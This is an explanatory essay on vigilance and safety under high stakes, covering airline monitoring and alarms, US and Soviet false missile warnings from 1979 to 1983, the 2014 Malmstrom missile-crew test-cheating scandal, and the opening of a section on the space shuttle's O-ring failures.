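
Airline flying is extremely safe, which supports the argument that high stakes keep people vigilant. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident to a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. If pilots monitored as poorly as the simulator results suggest, one might expect many more crashes.

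Part of the answer is that a crash usually requires several defenses to fail together. As an illustration, suppose that each of two pilots misses a dangerous change in altitude 25% of the time and that an alarm misses it 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss it in about 0.3% of cases:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003.

Dangerous changes are uncommon, so a crew with ordinary attention could go a whole career without an accident. But crew members and alarms don't always fail independently. On Eastern 401, the same burned-out light distracted everyone in the cockpit, and they ignored the altitude warning chime as well.

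Many of the defenses exist because of earlier crashes. After Eastern 401, airlines gave one pilot the explicit job of monitoring and wrote the altitude callouts into their procedures. The NTSB also urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to speed up a rule on devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. It asked the FAA to consider procedures for controllers to help crews whose altitude looked wrong.

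With an alarm, a pilot only has to respond to a noise instead of checking the airspeed every few seconds in case it has fallen. On the Asiana flight, the instructor pushed the engine levers forward about four seconds after a low-speed alert sounded, though he had noticed the low speed about seven seconds before the alert. The alert came just as the crew was losing its last chance to climb away. The NTSB's recommendations included a better system for warning crews when an airplane's speed and height are getting low, and more practice in flying by hand for Asiana's pilots, the trade magazine ISHN reported.

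Alarms work only if pilots believe them, and people who often hear an alarm sound for no reason learn to wait, as the Miami controller did. More automation can also make pilots even less involved. Casner and Schooler mention that an attempt to improve monitoring with electronic checklists raised this concern. They suggest teaching pilots how badly people do two things at once, and giving them reminders when an interruption has pulled them away from a task. They also mention a proposal to give pilots more instruments to check, but point out that pilots already had a formal duty to monitor altitude and still missed callouts.

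Incident reporting lets airlines correct some problems before anyone dies. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and close calls, and the FAA generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A pilot who almost descends through the wrong altitude therefore has a reason to report it. Regulators now also treat monitoring as something airlines must teach, and in 2022 the FAA advised airlines to train pilots in it together with hand flying and the use of automated systems.

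Pilots' attention is still useful. They made three-quarters of their callouts in the simulator, and accident reports leave out the altitude errors that pilots catch. The safety record also owes a great deal to reliable engines and good weather forecasts, so we can't use it to measure exactly how much vigilance contributes. Nor is it evidence that fear of death keeps pilots constantly attentive, because their attention lapses even when someone is checking.

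High stakes did shape aviation in another way. Because crashes are public and horrifying, they led investigators, regulators and airlines to spend years building defenses against a repeat of the last one. They had months to examine a single chime that a tired or distracted crew had a few seconds to notice. But they relied on wreckage and flight recordings, which they had only after a crash.

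## False missile warnings in the United States and the Soviet Union, 1979 to 1983

The officers who watched for missile attacks during the Cold War had two disasters to avoid. If they missed a real attack, it might destroy their country's bombers, missiles and leaders before anyone could respond, and if they believed a false warning, their own side might start a nuclear war. They had to get it right without the kind of lessons the NTSB draws from crashes, because nobody could investigate a mistaken nuclear war in the same way. Few jobs have had higher stakes, but the officers could not tell from the stakes alone which mistake to fear more.

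### Who watched what

The US warning system relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine just after launch, and radars on the ground picked up the missile itself some minutes later. Because they detect different things, something that fools one will usually not fool the other. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, describe four command posts that used the data:

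- The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, received data from every sensor and sent its analysis to the other three.
- The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the nuclear bombers.
- The National Military Command Center was in the Pentagon.
- An alternate center in Maryland backed up the Pentagon's.

All four also received data directly from the satellites and from the newer radars that watched for missiles launched by submarines. Only NORAD received data from the radars that would track intercontinental missiles. An officer at SAC could therefore see some of the raw data alongside NORAD's analysis of all the data.

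When the data looked threatening or unclear, the command posts held a telephone conference. The lowest level, a missile display conference, involved only the officers on duty. There were 1,622 of these in 1979 and 2,228 in the first half of 1980, or about 12 a day. Most of the 3,850 concerned harmless events or changes to the sensors, and 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. The next level, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started precautions to help forces survive an attack. Hart and Goldwater list four of these in 1979 and 1980. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

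So these officers had to judge nearly every day whether there was an attack, and the answer was always no. Mackworth's observers, by contrast, watched a pointer that hardly ever skipped.

The first of the four threat assessment conferences took place on 3 October 1979. A West Coast radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at four in the morning. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer at the Pentagon should "technically" have started a further emergency call to bring in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense. The officer considered doing so but did not, because no second radar had detected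 a missile and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling that NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system.

The duty officer judged the warning correctly, but he had to depart from the procedure to do so. If the missile had been real, his hesitation would have used up some of the four or five minutes that Odom thought the country's leaders had left.

### A realistic attack on the live displays

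Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, displays at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD staff had been testing their computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. Investigators at NORAD could not reproduce the fault in four months of tests. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

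Secretary of Defense Harold Brown's report on the false alarm of November 9, 1979, reached President Carter through the White House memos in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. They began the procedures for a mass attack, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. But within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the raw data did not support the warning. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and had detected nothing. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes, counting until NORAD was confident that no attack was under way.

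In the meantime, at least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Accounts disagree about whether any nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none did. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that missile launch crews received a preliminary warning, and Wright (2015) adds in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had the best access to the facts but also an interest in defending his department.

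NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing, but the Pentagon did not provide the money for it until after the alarm. Hart and Goldwater report that the approvals for a separate test facility then took less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18.

### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

Seven months later, displays again showed missiles that did not exist. The timeline below combines the senators' report, a memo from Brown to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980), and a chronology that NORAD's staff wrote in July. These accounts differ by about a minute on when the alarm began.

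| Eastern time, a.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it shows 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD gives the all-clear, because no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | With SAC's display now clear, the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
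| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
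| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Everyone noticed this warning, but nobody seems to have believed it for long. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no attack, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Soon after 2:39, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed, which people there had good reason to doubt.

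The military kept responding for half an hour, although NORAD had given the all-clear within about three minutes. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, the higher-level one, 24 minutes into the alarm. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This explanation seems generous, because the same officer could have ended the incident at the lower level, and a threat assessment conference was a poor way to calm people down, since it set off precautions of its own. The Pacific Command launched its plane because of the conference, and the plane stayed in the air for several hours.

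Part of the trouble was that officers in different places saw different data. The false missiles never appeared on NORAD's own screen, because its data came by another route, and NORAD couldn't see what its computer was sending to officers elsewhere. NORAD's staff had the best information, but they were answering questions about a display they couldn't see. Officers elsewhere could see that the satellites had detected nothing, but they depended on NORAD for data from the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles.

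The other part was the procedures. Brown told Carter that SAC starts its precautions even when it knows the data are ambiguous. In a second memo, *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained that bombers waiting on the ground had to go on higher alert after any missile warning, however unlikely. This is sensible under the threshold rule, because starting the engines uses some fuel and interrupts sleep, while waiting could mean losing the whole bomber force. The controller did not need to fear missing an attack, because the people who wrote his instructions had that fear in mind when they wrote them.

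But a low threshold makes sense only while the alarm carries some information. In six minutes, SAC's display had gone from 2 missiles to 200, to none, and then to 2,020. By then it was evidence of a broken computer and hardly evidence about the Soviet Union. The officers evidently understood this, but they seem to have lacked an accepted way of declaring the display untrustworthy and taking no further action.

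### The same fault three days later

The second alarm, on 6 June, is harder to excuse because engineers had by then installed a check meant to catch false messages. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on to the Department of Defense, SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon were also to keep a special telephone line open, so that officers could quickly overrule a false display. NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source.

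That afternoon the fault came back, and the new check did not stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate center's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

The Pentagon and NORAD did better this time. The Pentagon convened only the lowest-level conference, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended about four minutes after the first false missiles appeared. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that the presidential command plane, which had taxied into position on 3 June, did not move. But SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. Its display was still showing false missiles for most of that time, and SAC apparently waited for them to stop, even though NORAD had rejected the warning and everyone knew the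 same equipment had given a false warning three days before.

Investigators traced the alarms to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. This explains most of the false counts, but not the 6 missiles shown at the Pentagon or the 9,000 shown in Maryland for a few seconds during an earlier failure on 28 May. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

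NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and added a screen showing what it was sending to the others. SAC began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. Officers had already been able to make that comparison, but SAC had not required it.

### The call that woke Brzezinski

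One of these alarms nearly reached the president. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, retells a story he heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter, who would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to call the president, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

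The hour of the call and the numbers of missiles fit 3 June 1980 much better than November 1979. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) and *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) both give the June date, although Kimball still attributes the alarm to simulation software. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive gave that date in 2012, but the November alarm happened just before 9 a.m.

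If the June date is right, NORAD had given its first all-clear well before three o'clock, and Brzezinski may have been woken because of the threat assessment conference that was supposed to settle the matter. The story is secondhand and was written down years later, so its details aren't very reliable. It does suggest that senior officials can be alerted to a warning after the people below them have stopped believing it.

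### What Stanislav Petrov did

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the control center for the country's new warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest grade of reliability. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered it.

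That much is fairly secure, although most of the detail comes from interviews that Petrov gave years afterwards. According to Chatham House, the British policy institute, Petrov reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, or launch them all from one base. He also doubted the warning because he had no radar or telescope data to back up the satellites, which he knew were unreliable, and because he had a gut feeling that the United States would not attack in this way. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

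According to Chatham House, Petrov informed his superiors of the warning, as the rules required, and told them he thought it was false. The system may also have sent the alarm up the chain automatically. In the legend, he prevented a nuclear war by refusing to pass the warning on, and Forden and Kimball both repeat his statement that he refused. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a skeptical Russian account from the PIR Center, says that assessing the warning was not his job. A higher center would have compared it with radar data before anything reached the country's leaders. Vasily Lata, a retired general, told the account's author that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system for deciding on a launch. The PIR Center also notes that Petrov's story changed between interviews, for example on whether he had relied on the soldiers watching the monitors.

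Soviet leaders probably would not have launched missiles because of satellite warnings alone. Historians generally think they planned to retaliate once an attack had begun, not on a warning. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the General Staff might have issued a preliminary command, which would have prepared the system to transmit a launch order. That would have been dangerous at such a tense time, but war would still have required several more decisions.

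The PIR Center goes too far when it calls the night a routine moment. Petrov had to contradict a computer warning with the highest possible confidence level, without knowing what his superiors would do with his answer. If he really thought the odds were even, calling the warning false makes sense only if starting a war by mistake seemed at least as bad to him as missing an attack. Someone who feared only a missed attack would have reported the warning as real.

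Another officer might have weighed the evidence differently. Petrov, who was filling in for a sick colleague that night, was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who knew him, thought that nobody had trained him to tick boxes and accept what the computer reported. Forden pointed out that Petrov was reassured because the system showed only five missiles. If sunlight had made it show hundreds, the Soviet Union might have launched its own by mistake. The American displays in November 1979 did show a convincing all-out attack, so Petrov's reasoning would not have helped the officers watching them. They needed radars and satellites that were working normally and showed no missiles.

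### Reading a record of survived alarms

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly evaluated the false information the electronics produced. They denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. Brown went further and told Carter that the human safeguards would catch every false alarm, whatever its source. A good deal of evidence supports the senators. Officers recognized each alarm as false within minutes. The precautions they took were reversible, and many people would have had to make further decisions before anyone fired a missile.

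The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines these alarms, was much less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he makes three main points. The outcomes could have been worse in other circumstances, such as a Soviet missile test during the alarm or a political crisis. The false warnings were also symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. And officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator, which let them go on thinking of the system as foolproof. (His wider theory of accidents comes up later, with aircraft carriers and air traffic control.)

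The documents support some of this. In his cover note on the November alarm, Brzezinski told Carter that the system had been "vindicated." After the alarms of June 1980, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the military could not be left to review the problem alone. But by 17 July he opposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war. In *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, Odom (1980) warned that it might lead to debates about the command system's weaknesses, "debates we cannot win." Brown, however, seems not to have been complacent. In June he called the situation "very serious" and warned Carter to expect more false alarms from other causes.

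Sagan's first scenario can be roughly checked against the rate of Soviet missile tests, which was 50 to 60 a year. If the tests came at random times, the chance of one starting during a false alarm was about 1 in 300 for a 33-minute alarm and about 1 in 1,600 for a six-minute alarm. The direction of flight would have led officers to dismiss most tests, but not all. In March 1980, the possible path of one Soviet test missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), SAC raised its readiness and the presidential command plane began to roll before the conference ended five minutes later.

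A political crisis is the more worrying possibility. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Controllers had confused it on radar with an American reconnaissance plane flying in the area. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but nobody on the ground took this as a reason to stop. Those involved were certainly alert and took the threat seriously, but their fear of an intruder made the mistaken identification more believable.

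The good outcomes are weak evidence that the safeguards were reliable. If each serious alarm had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to nuclear war, the United States would still have had about an 81% chance of avoiding war through all four of its threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. With a one in a million chance per alarm, it would almost certainly have avoided war, so the same record would be likely in either case.

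A longer list of alarms would help less than it seems to, because if one had ended in an all-out nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. Anyone able to count the alarms will find that they all ended well, whether the odds were excellent or terrible. The number of independent checks that still stood between each alarm and a launch is more informative. In the American cases there were several, beginning with sensors that detected no missiles. In Petrov's case there were fewer, and what his superiors would have done is partly guesswork.

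The officers' record is also incomplete because no real attack ever came. It contains false alarms and correct rejections but no hits or misses, so nobody can calculate d′ from it. An officer who had called every warning false without looking at the screen would also have been right every time. Brown worried about a similar problem, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion among the command posts even after the posts had identified the June data as false, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They also doubted that any checklist could cover every case. Short of a war, only exercises and tests could show how the controllers would handle a real attack.

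## Nuclear missile crews and the demand for perfect test scores

Each month, the officers who would launch America's land-based nuclear missiles had to take three written tests on subjects such as launch codes and war orders, and practice in a simulator. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at one of its three missile bases had been texting each other the test answers.

The three bases (Malmstrom in Montana, Minot in North Dakota and F.E. Warren in Wyoming) had 150 missiles each. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, 90 officers went down each day to control centers 40 to 60 feet underground. They worked in pairs on 24-hour shifts called alerts, and most were in their twenties. Their switches could launch 10 to 50 warheads, each about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But their routines hardly varied, and between checklists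 they could watch television, read or take turns sleeping. The missile crews waited for a launch order that never came, whereas the officers at the warning centers had to judge possible threats almost daily.

### Open doors and shared answers

A blast door protects each control center from intruders, and the crew must keep it shut while one of them sleeps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) describes two violations in spring 2013. At Minot, an officer left the door open for a food delivery while the other officer slept. At Malmstrom, a maintenance team came in while one crew member slept, and the crew's commander reportedly told the deputy to lie about it. Former crew members told the Center for Public Integrity that leaving the door open had long been common, a pattern that resembles the normalization of deviance Vaughan found at NASA.

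Minot's crews also did poorly in an inspection that March, though they passed. Lieutenant Colonel Jay Folds, one of their commanders, wrote to them of "such rot in the crew force" that officers from other bases would have to cover shifts. He told them to stop questioning orders and promised consequences for anyone who spoke badly of the work. The base took 17 officers off alert duty according to the Center for Public Integrity, or 19 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Associated Press. Air Force Times' *Disciplinary acts against Air Force nuke officers topped 16* (2014) reports that in June the Air Force dismissed the commander responsible for training Minot's launch officers.

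Investigators looking into illegal drugs discovered the cheating at Malmstrom when they searched officers' phones and found test material. It had gone on from about November 2011 to November 2013. Burns (2014) noted in *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* that a Pentagon advisory group had called the nuclear force "professional, disciplined, committed and attentive" in April 2013. That October, inspectors at Malmstrom found "zero errors or deficiencies," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

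Air Force leaders gave several different counts of the officers involved. The early counts come from a January transcript, the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room* (2014), and the later ones from a March transcript, the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014).

| Officers | When announced | What the number measures |
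|---|---|---|
| 34 | 15 January | One officer who sent answers, 16 who received them from that officer, and 17 who came forward |
| 92 | 30 January | Everyone suspected of cheating or of knowing about it, with about 40 suspected of direct involvement |
| 79 | 27 March | Officers against whom the main investigation found evidence, out of 88 whose cases it reviewed |
| 100 | 27 March | Everyone implicated by then, including those the investigation had cleared |

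The figure of 79 is the most reliable, but it leaves out about ten officers whose cases stayed with criminal investigators, mostly over classified material. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing. The 79 made up roughly four in ten of Malmstrom's launch officers, who numbered about 190.

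### What the Holmes report found

Lieutenant General James Holmes, who led the main investigation, concluded in a report completed in February 2014 that senior leaders had demanded a "zero defect" culture that was "unrealistic and unobtainable." The passing score on the monthly tests was 90%, but commanders often used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers came to regard 95% as a failure.

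The arithmetic supports Holmes. Each test had about 30 questions, and officers averaged about 95% when the Air Force later retested them without notice. If an officer has a 95% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect score on one test is about 21%, and the chance of three perfect scores in a month is about 1%. A commander whose officers kept getting perfect scores therefore had good reason to suspect the tests.

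Many officers thought their commanders did know. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, 60.2% of those surveyed agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of "improper behavior," and another 10.4% declined to answer. One officer called the squadron's leaders "just another generation of cheaters." The survey question did not mention sharing answers, but Holmes's team took the result to mean that squadron leaders knew about it. The investigation also found that no commander knew about the specific cheating at Malmstrom. Both findings can be true, since a commander can suspect that officers help each other on tests and avoid learning the details.

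The Air Force fired nine of Malmstrom's leaders for poor oversight and let the base's top commander resign. It treated the cheating as a local problem. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear missile and bomber forces, said four officers were at the center of it and it would probably never have happened without them.

That is hard to believe, because three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who had probably learned the practice from others. Holmes's team heard that instructors at the training school in California had led students to expect help on tests before they reached a missile base. Former officers told several news organizations that cheating was widespread. GBH's *To stop cheating nuclear officers ditch the grades* (2014) reports that some told the radio network NPR it had gone on at F.E. Warren. One former missile officer told NPR that most people had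 joined in.

Wilson said investigators had found no evidence of cheating at the other bases. They had spoken to leaders and focus groups there, and the Air Force had asked every crew member about compromised tests. But when reporters asked about a forensic search like the one at Malmstrom, Wilson said only that no phone evidence had led to another base. So the Air Force was relying on officers to volunteer damaging information, even though people in the force feared that any mistake could end their careers.

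### How a demand for perfection hides mistakes

The pressure for perfect scores grew partly out of an incident in August 2007, when Air Force personnel mistakenly loaded six nuclear warheads onto a bomber at Minot and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about a day and a half. A former officer quoted in *High Plains Grifters* (Thompson, 2014) said that the Air Force then kept making the tests harder to prove that the force was improving. Cheating increased as the tests got harder. Inspections also became tougher, while years of staff cuts had left fewer people to prepare for them.

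The high stakes led commanders to treat every error as intolerable, which gave officers a strong reason to hide their errors.

*Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis that draws heavily on the Holmes report, describes how this worked. When an alert went well, nothing happened, so commanders had few ways to tell a good officer from an average one. They relied on test scores, and any wrong answer counted against an officer. Crews came to see pointing out their own errors as "counterproductive." Training sessions had become tests too, and deputies were reluctant to ask questions. Commanders wanted high averages to show their own superiors, so they had little reason to look closely at how crews got those scores.

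Failing a test also burdened an officer's colleagues, who had to cover the officer's alerts until he or she had retrained and passed. After the Air Force suspended the 92 suspects, the remaining officers at Malmstrom went from eight alerts a month to ten. Officers worked in pairs underground and were used to helping each other, so sharing an answer could feel like teamwork. The former officer in Thompson's article felt guilty about cheating at first but eventually joined in.

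A simple calculation shows why harsh penalties for honest mistakes can backfire. Let H be what an imperfect score costs an officer, C the cost of being caught cheating, and q the chance of being caught. If cheating guarantees a perfect score, a purely self-interested officer gains from it whenever qC is less than H, or

q < H / C.

If the penalty for an imperfect score is half as severe as the penalty for being caught cheating, an officer who expects to make a mistake is better off cheating unless the chance of being caught is at least 50%. If the penalty for an honest mistake is only a hundredth as severe, a 1% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. At Malmstrom the chance seems to have been low, since the cheating lasted two years and came out only because of a drug case. Commanders who punish honest mistakes more severely therefore have to police cheating more strictly to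 keep it from increasing.

The commanders also lost the information the tests were supposed to give them. If a third of a squadron misunderstands a procedure and says so, an instructor can explain it the next morning, but if everyone copies the right answer, the commander sees a perfect score and the misunderstanding remains. Aviation regulators avoid some of this loss by generally not punishing pilots who report their own mistakes.

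### What the officers still knew

The evidence suggests that the people in charge of nuclear missiles knew how to do their jobs. Soon after the scandal broke, the Air Force gave about 500 launch officers at all three bases a new test without notice, and only 22 failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, written when 472 had taken the test and 21 had failed, reports that the pass rate was in line with past averages. If officers had been cheating in order to pass, the rate should have dropped.

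The 34 officers already under suspicion did not take the retest, so Wilson went too far when he said it had shown that none of the cheaters needed to cheat to pass. But the Air Force had not yet identified the other 58 of the eventual 92 suspects, so most of them presumably took it. With so few failures overall, most of those 58 must have passed. This suggests that they mostly knew the material, and that the larger problem was their dishonesty about what they didn't know.

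There is also no sign that the cheating made an accidental launch more likely. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that the nuclear mission had many other checks besides these tests, including simulator sessions and outside inspections. Wilson said that it relied on redundancy in the design of the weapons, standard procedures and teamwork. Both had an interest in reassuring the public, but Wilson also used this point to criticize his own service, arguing that a system that can tolerate individual mistakes doesn't need people who never make any. A reporter asked James what the test was for if so many people could cheat on it without affecting safety. She answered that the retest had given the Air Force confidence, but this didn't really explain why an imperfect score should hold back an officer's career.

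The cheating did some harm, because one of the shared answers was classified. The open blast doors are more worrying, because those crews were bypassing a physical safeguard.

Poor career prospects also help explain the cheating. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) describes how the missile force lost people, money and prestige after the Cold War, while the rest of the Air Force fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. In a 2008 survey of people who worked with nuclear weapons, only 37% of those in the Air Force wanted to do such work until they retired, compared with 62% in the Navy. None of the 15 trainees Holmes's team spoke to wanted to be a missile officer. The usual reward for doing the job well was a post above ground with fewer alerts, so many officers wanted perfect scores so they could spend less time with the missiles.

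These officers knew better than almost anyone what their weapons could do. But the chance that a wrong answer on a monthly test would matter in a war was tiny, while it could immediately affect a promotion. More destructive weapons would hardly have changed how the officers weighed those risks, but a commander who cared less about the last few percentage points might have.

### Reforms after 2014

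The Air Force first stopped recording scores and graded the monthly tests only as pass or fail, with 90% still required to pass. It later replaced the tests with an extra monthly simulator session, where crews could make mistakes without losing their place on alert duty. Wilson told the officers at Malmstrom that it was "okay to fail."

The Air Force also tried to make the job more attractive. It shifted $160 million to the missile force, paid for new trucks and long-delayed repairs, and set aside more than 700 additional posts for the command that runs the three bases. Under a new career plan, officers would spend three years on crews and then three as instructors or evaluators, so that experienced people would stay in the missile force.

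Lowther returned to the bases a year after the scandal and found that the Air Force had carried out or begun 98% of the recommendations from its main improvement program. He had served on the Holmes investigation, so he was well informed but not neutral. Some experienced officers told him they worried that the money and people would go elsewhere once the leadership changed. They had reason to worry, because the Air Force had already reorganized its nuclear forces in 2009 after the missing warheads, and that had not prevented the scandals of 2013.

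Seven years later, the Pentagon was still working through the 175 recommendations from the wider nuclear reviews of 2014. In *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), the GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, reported continued progress but said the Pentagon could do more to monitor long-standing problems. That progress is weak evidence that officers have become more honest about their mistakes. If the reforms worked, commanders should at first have heard about more mistakes, and a base that reported none would still be a reason for concern.

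## The space shuttle and the lessons people draw from near misses

Unlike the missile crews, who hid their mistakes, many of the engineers on NASA's space shuttle put their worries in writing. The shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that carried astronauts into orbit between 1981 and 2011. The shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. In both cases, NASA had known about the fault for years and had seen shuttles survive it many times.

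The stakes were clear before the accident. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes NASA's own December 1982 entry for the joint that failed, which gives the effect of a leak as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew."

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Each was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments. Putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from the rings. At ignition, the rising pressure would push on the putty and compress the air behind it, and that air would press the first ring into the gap. If the first ring failed to seal, the second would take over. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

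In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a booster case at about one and a half times its working pressure. The metal walls of the joint bent apart instead of together, which widened the gap the sealing rings had to fill. Thiokol's engineers didn't expect this to cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure." The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo. NASA did fit larger rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tighten the joint), and decided that these made the design safe enough.

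NASA originally classified the joint as having a backup. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once the pressure passed 40% of its expected maximum, so they reclassified the joint as having none. The shuttle program's rules required a backup for such a part. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at headquarters, told the commission that people in the program had thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had."

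### How damage became normal

By then the O-rings had already burned once. The table lists the main episodes, with joint temperatures from the Rogers Commission.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found afterwards | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 70°F | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a first ring | The top-level review before the next flight did not mention it |
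| 10th, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a segment joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted that erosion might happen again |
| 15th, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot past the first ring in two segment joints, and heat damage to a second ring | Engineers judged such cold unlikely to recur |
| 17th, April 1985 | 75°F | A first ring had failed in a nozzle joint, and the second had eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
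| 22nd, October 1985 | 75°F | Soot past the first ring in two segment joints | Flights continued |

The erosion on the second flight was the deepest ever found on a first ring in a segment joint, so later damage of that kind never exceeded what the shuttle had already survived. But damage became more frequent, and the gas got farther.

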